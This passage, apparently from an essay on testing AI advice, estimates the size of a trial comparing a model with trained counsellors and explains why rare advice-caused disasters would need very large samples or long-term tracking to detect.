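For a small difference of d = 0.2, this gives 392 people per group. A trial with three groups, one using a model, one seeing a trained counsellor and one doing neither, would need about 1,200 people, less than a fifth of the number in the 2026 version of the British trial. If each person in the counselling group had six hour-long sessions, the trial would need about 2,350 hours of counsellors' time. Many counsellors would have to share the work so that the result didn't depend on the skill of a few, which would raise these numbers somewhat.

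The harder problem is deciding what counts as doing better. Researchers could ask each person at the start what they hoped to settle, then ask six months or a year later whether they had settled it and whether they regretted how they did it. If the advice concerned other people, researchers could ask them too. In the case of the trust fund, the spouse's opinion would matter at least as much as the husband's.

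Even this trial would provide little evidence about the large errors that Cotton-Barratt's definition of wisdom is about. If none of the 392 people who consulted a model suffered a disaster because of its advice, the true rate could still be as high as about one in 130. Ruling out a rate of one in 10,000 would take about 30,000 people. An experiment that large is unlikely, so evidence about rare disasters will probably have to come from tracking ordinary users over years.
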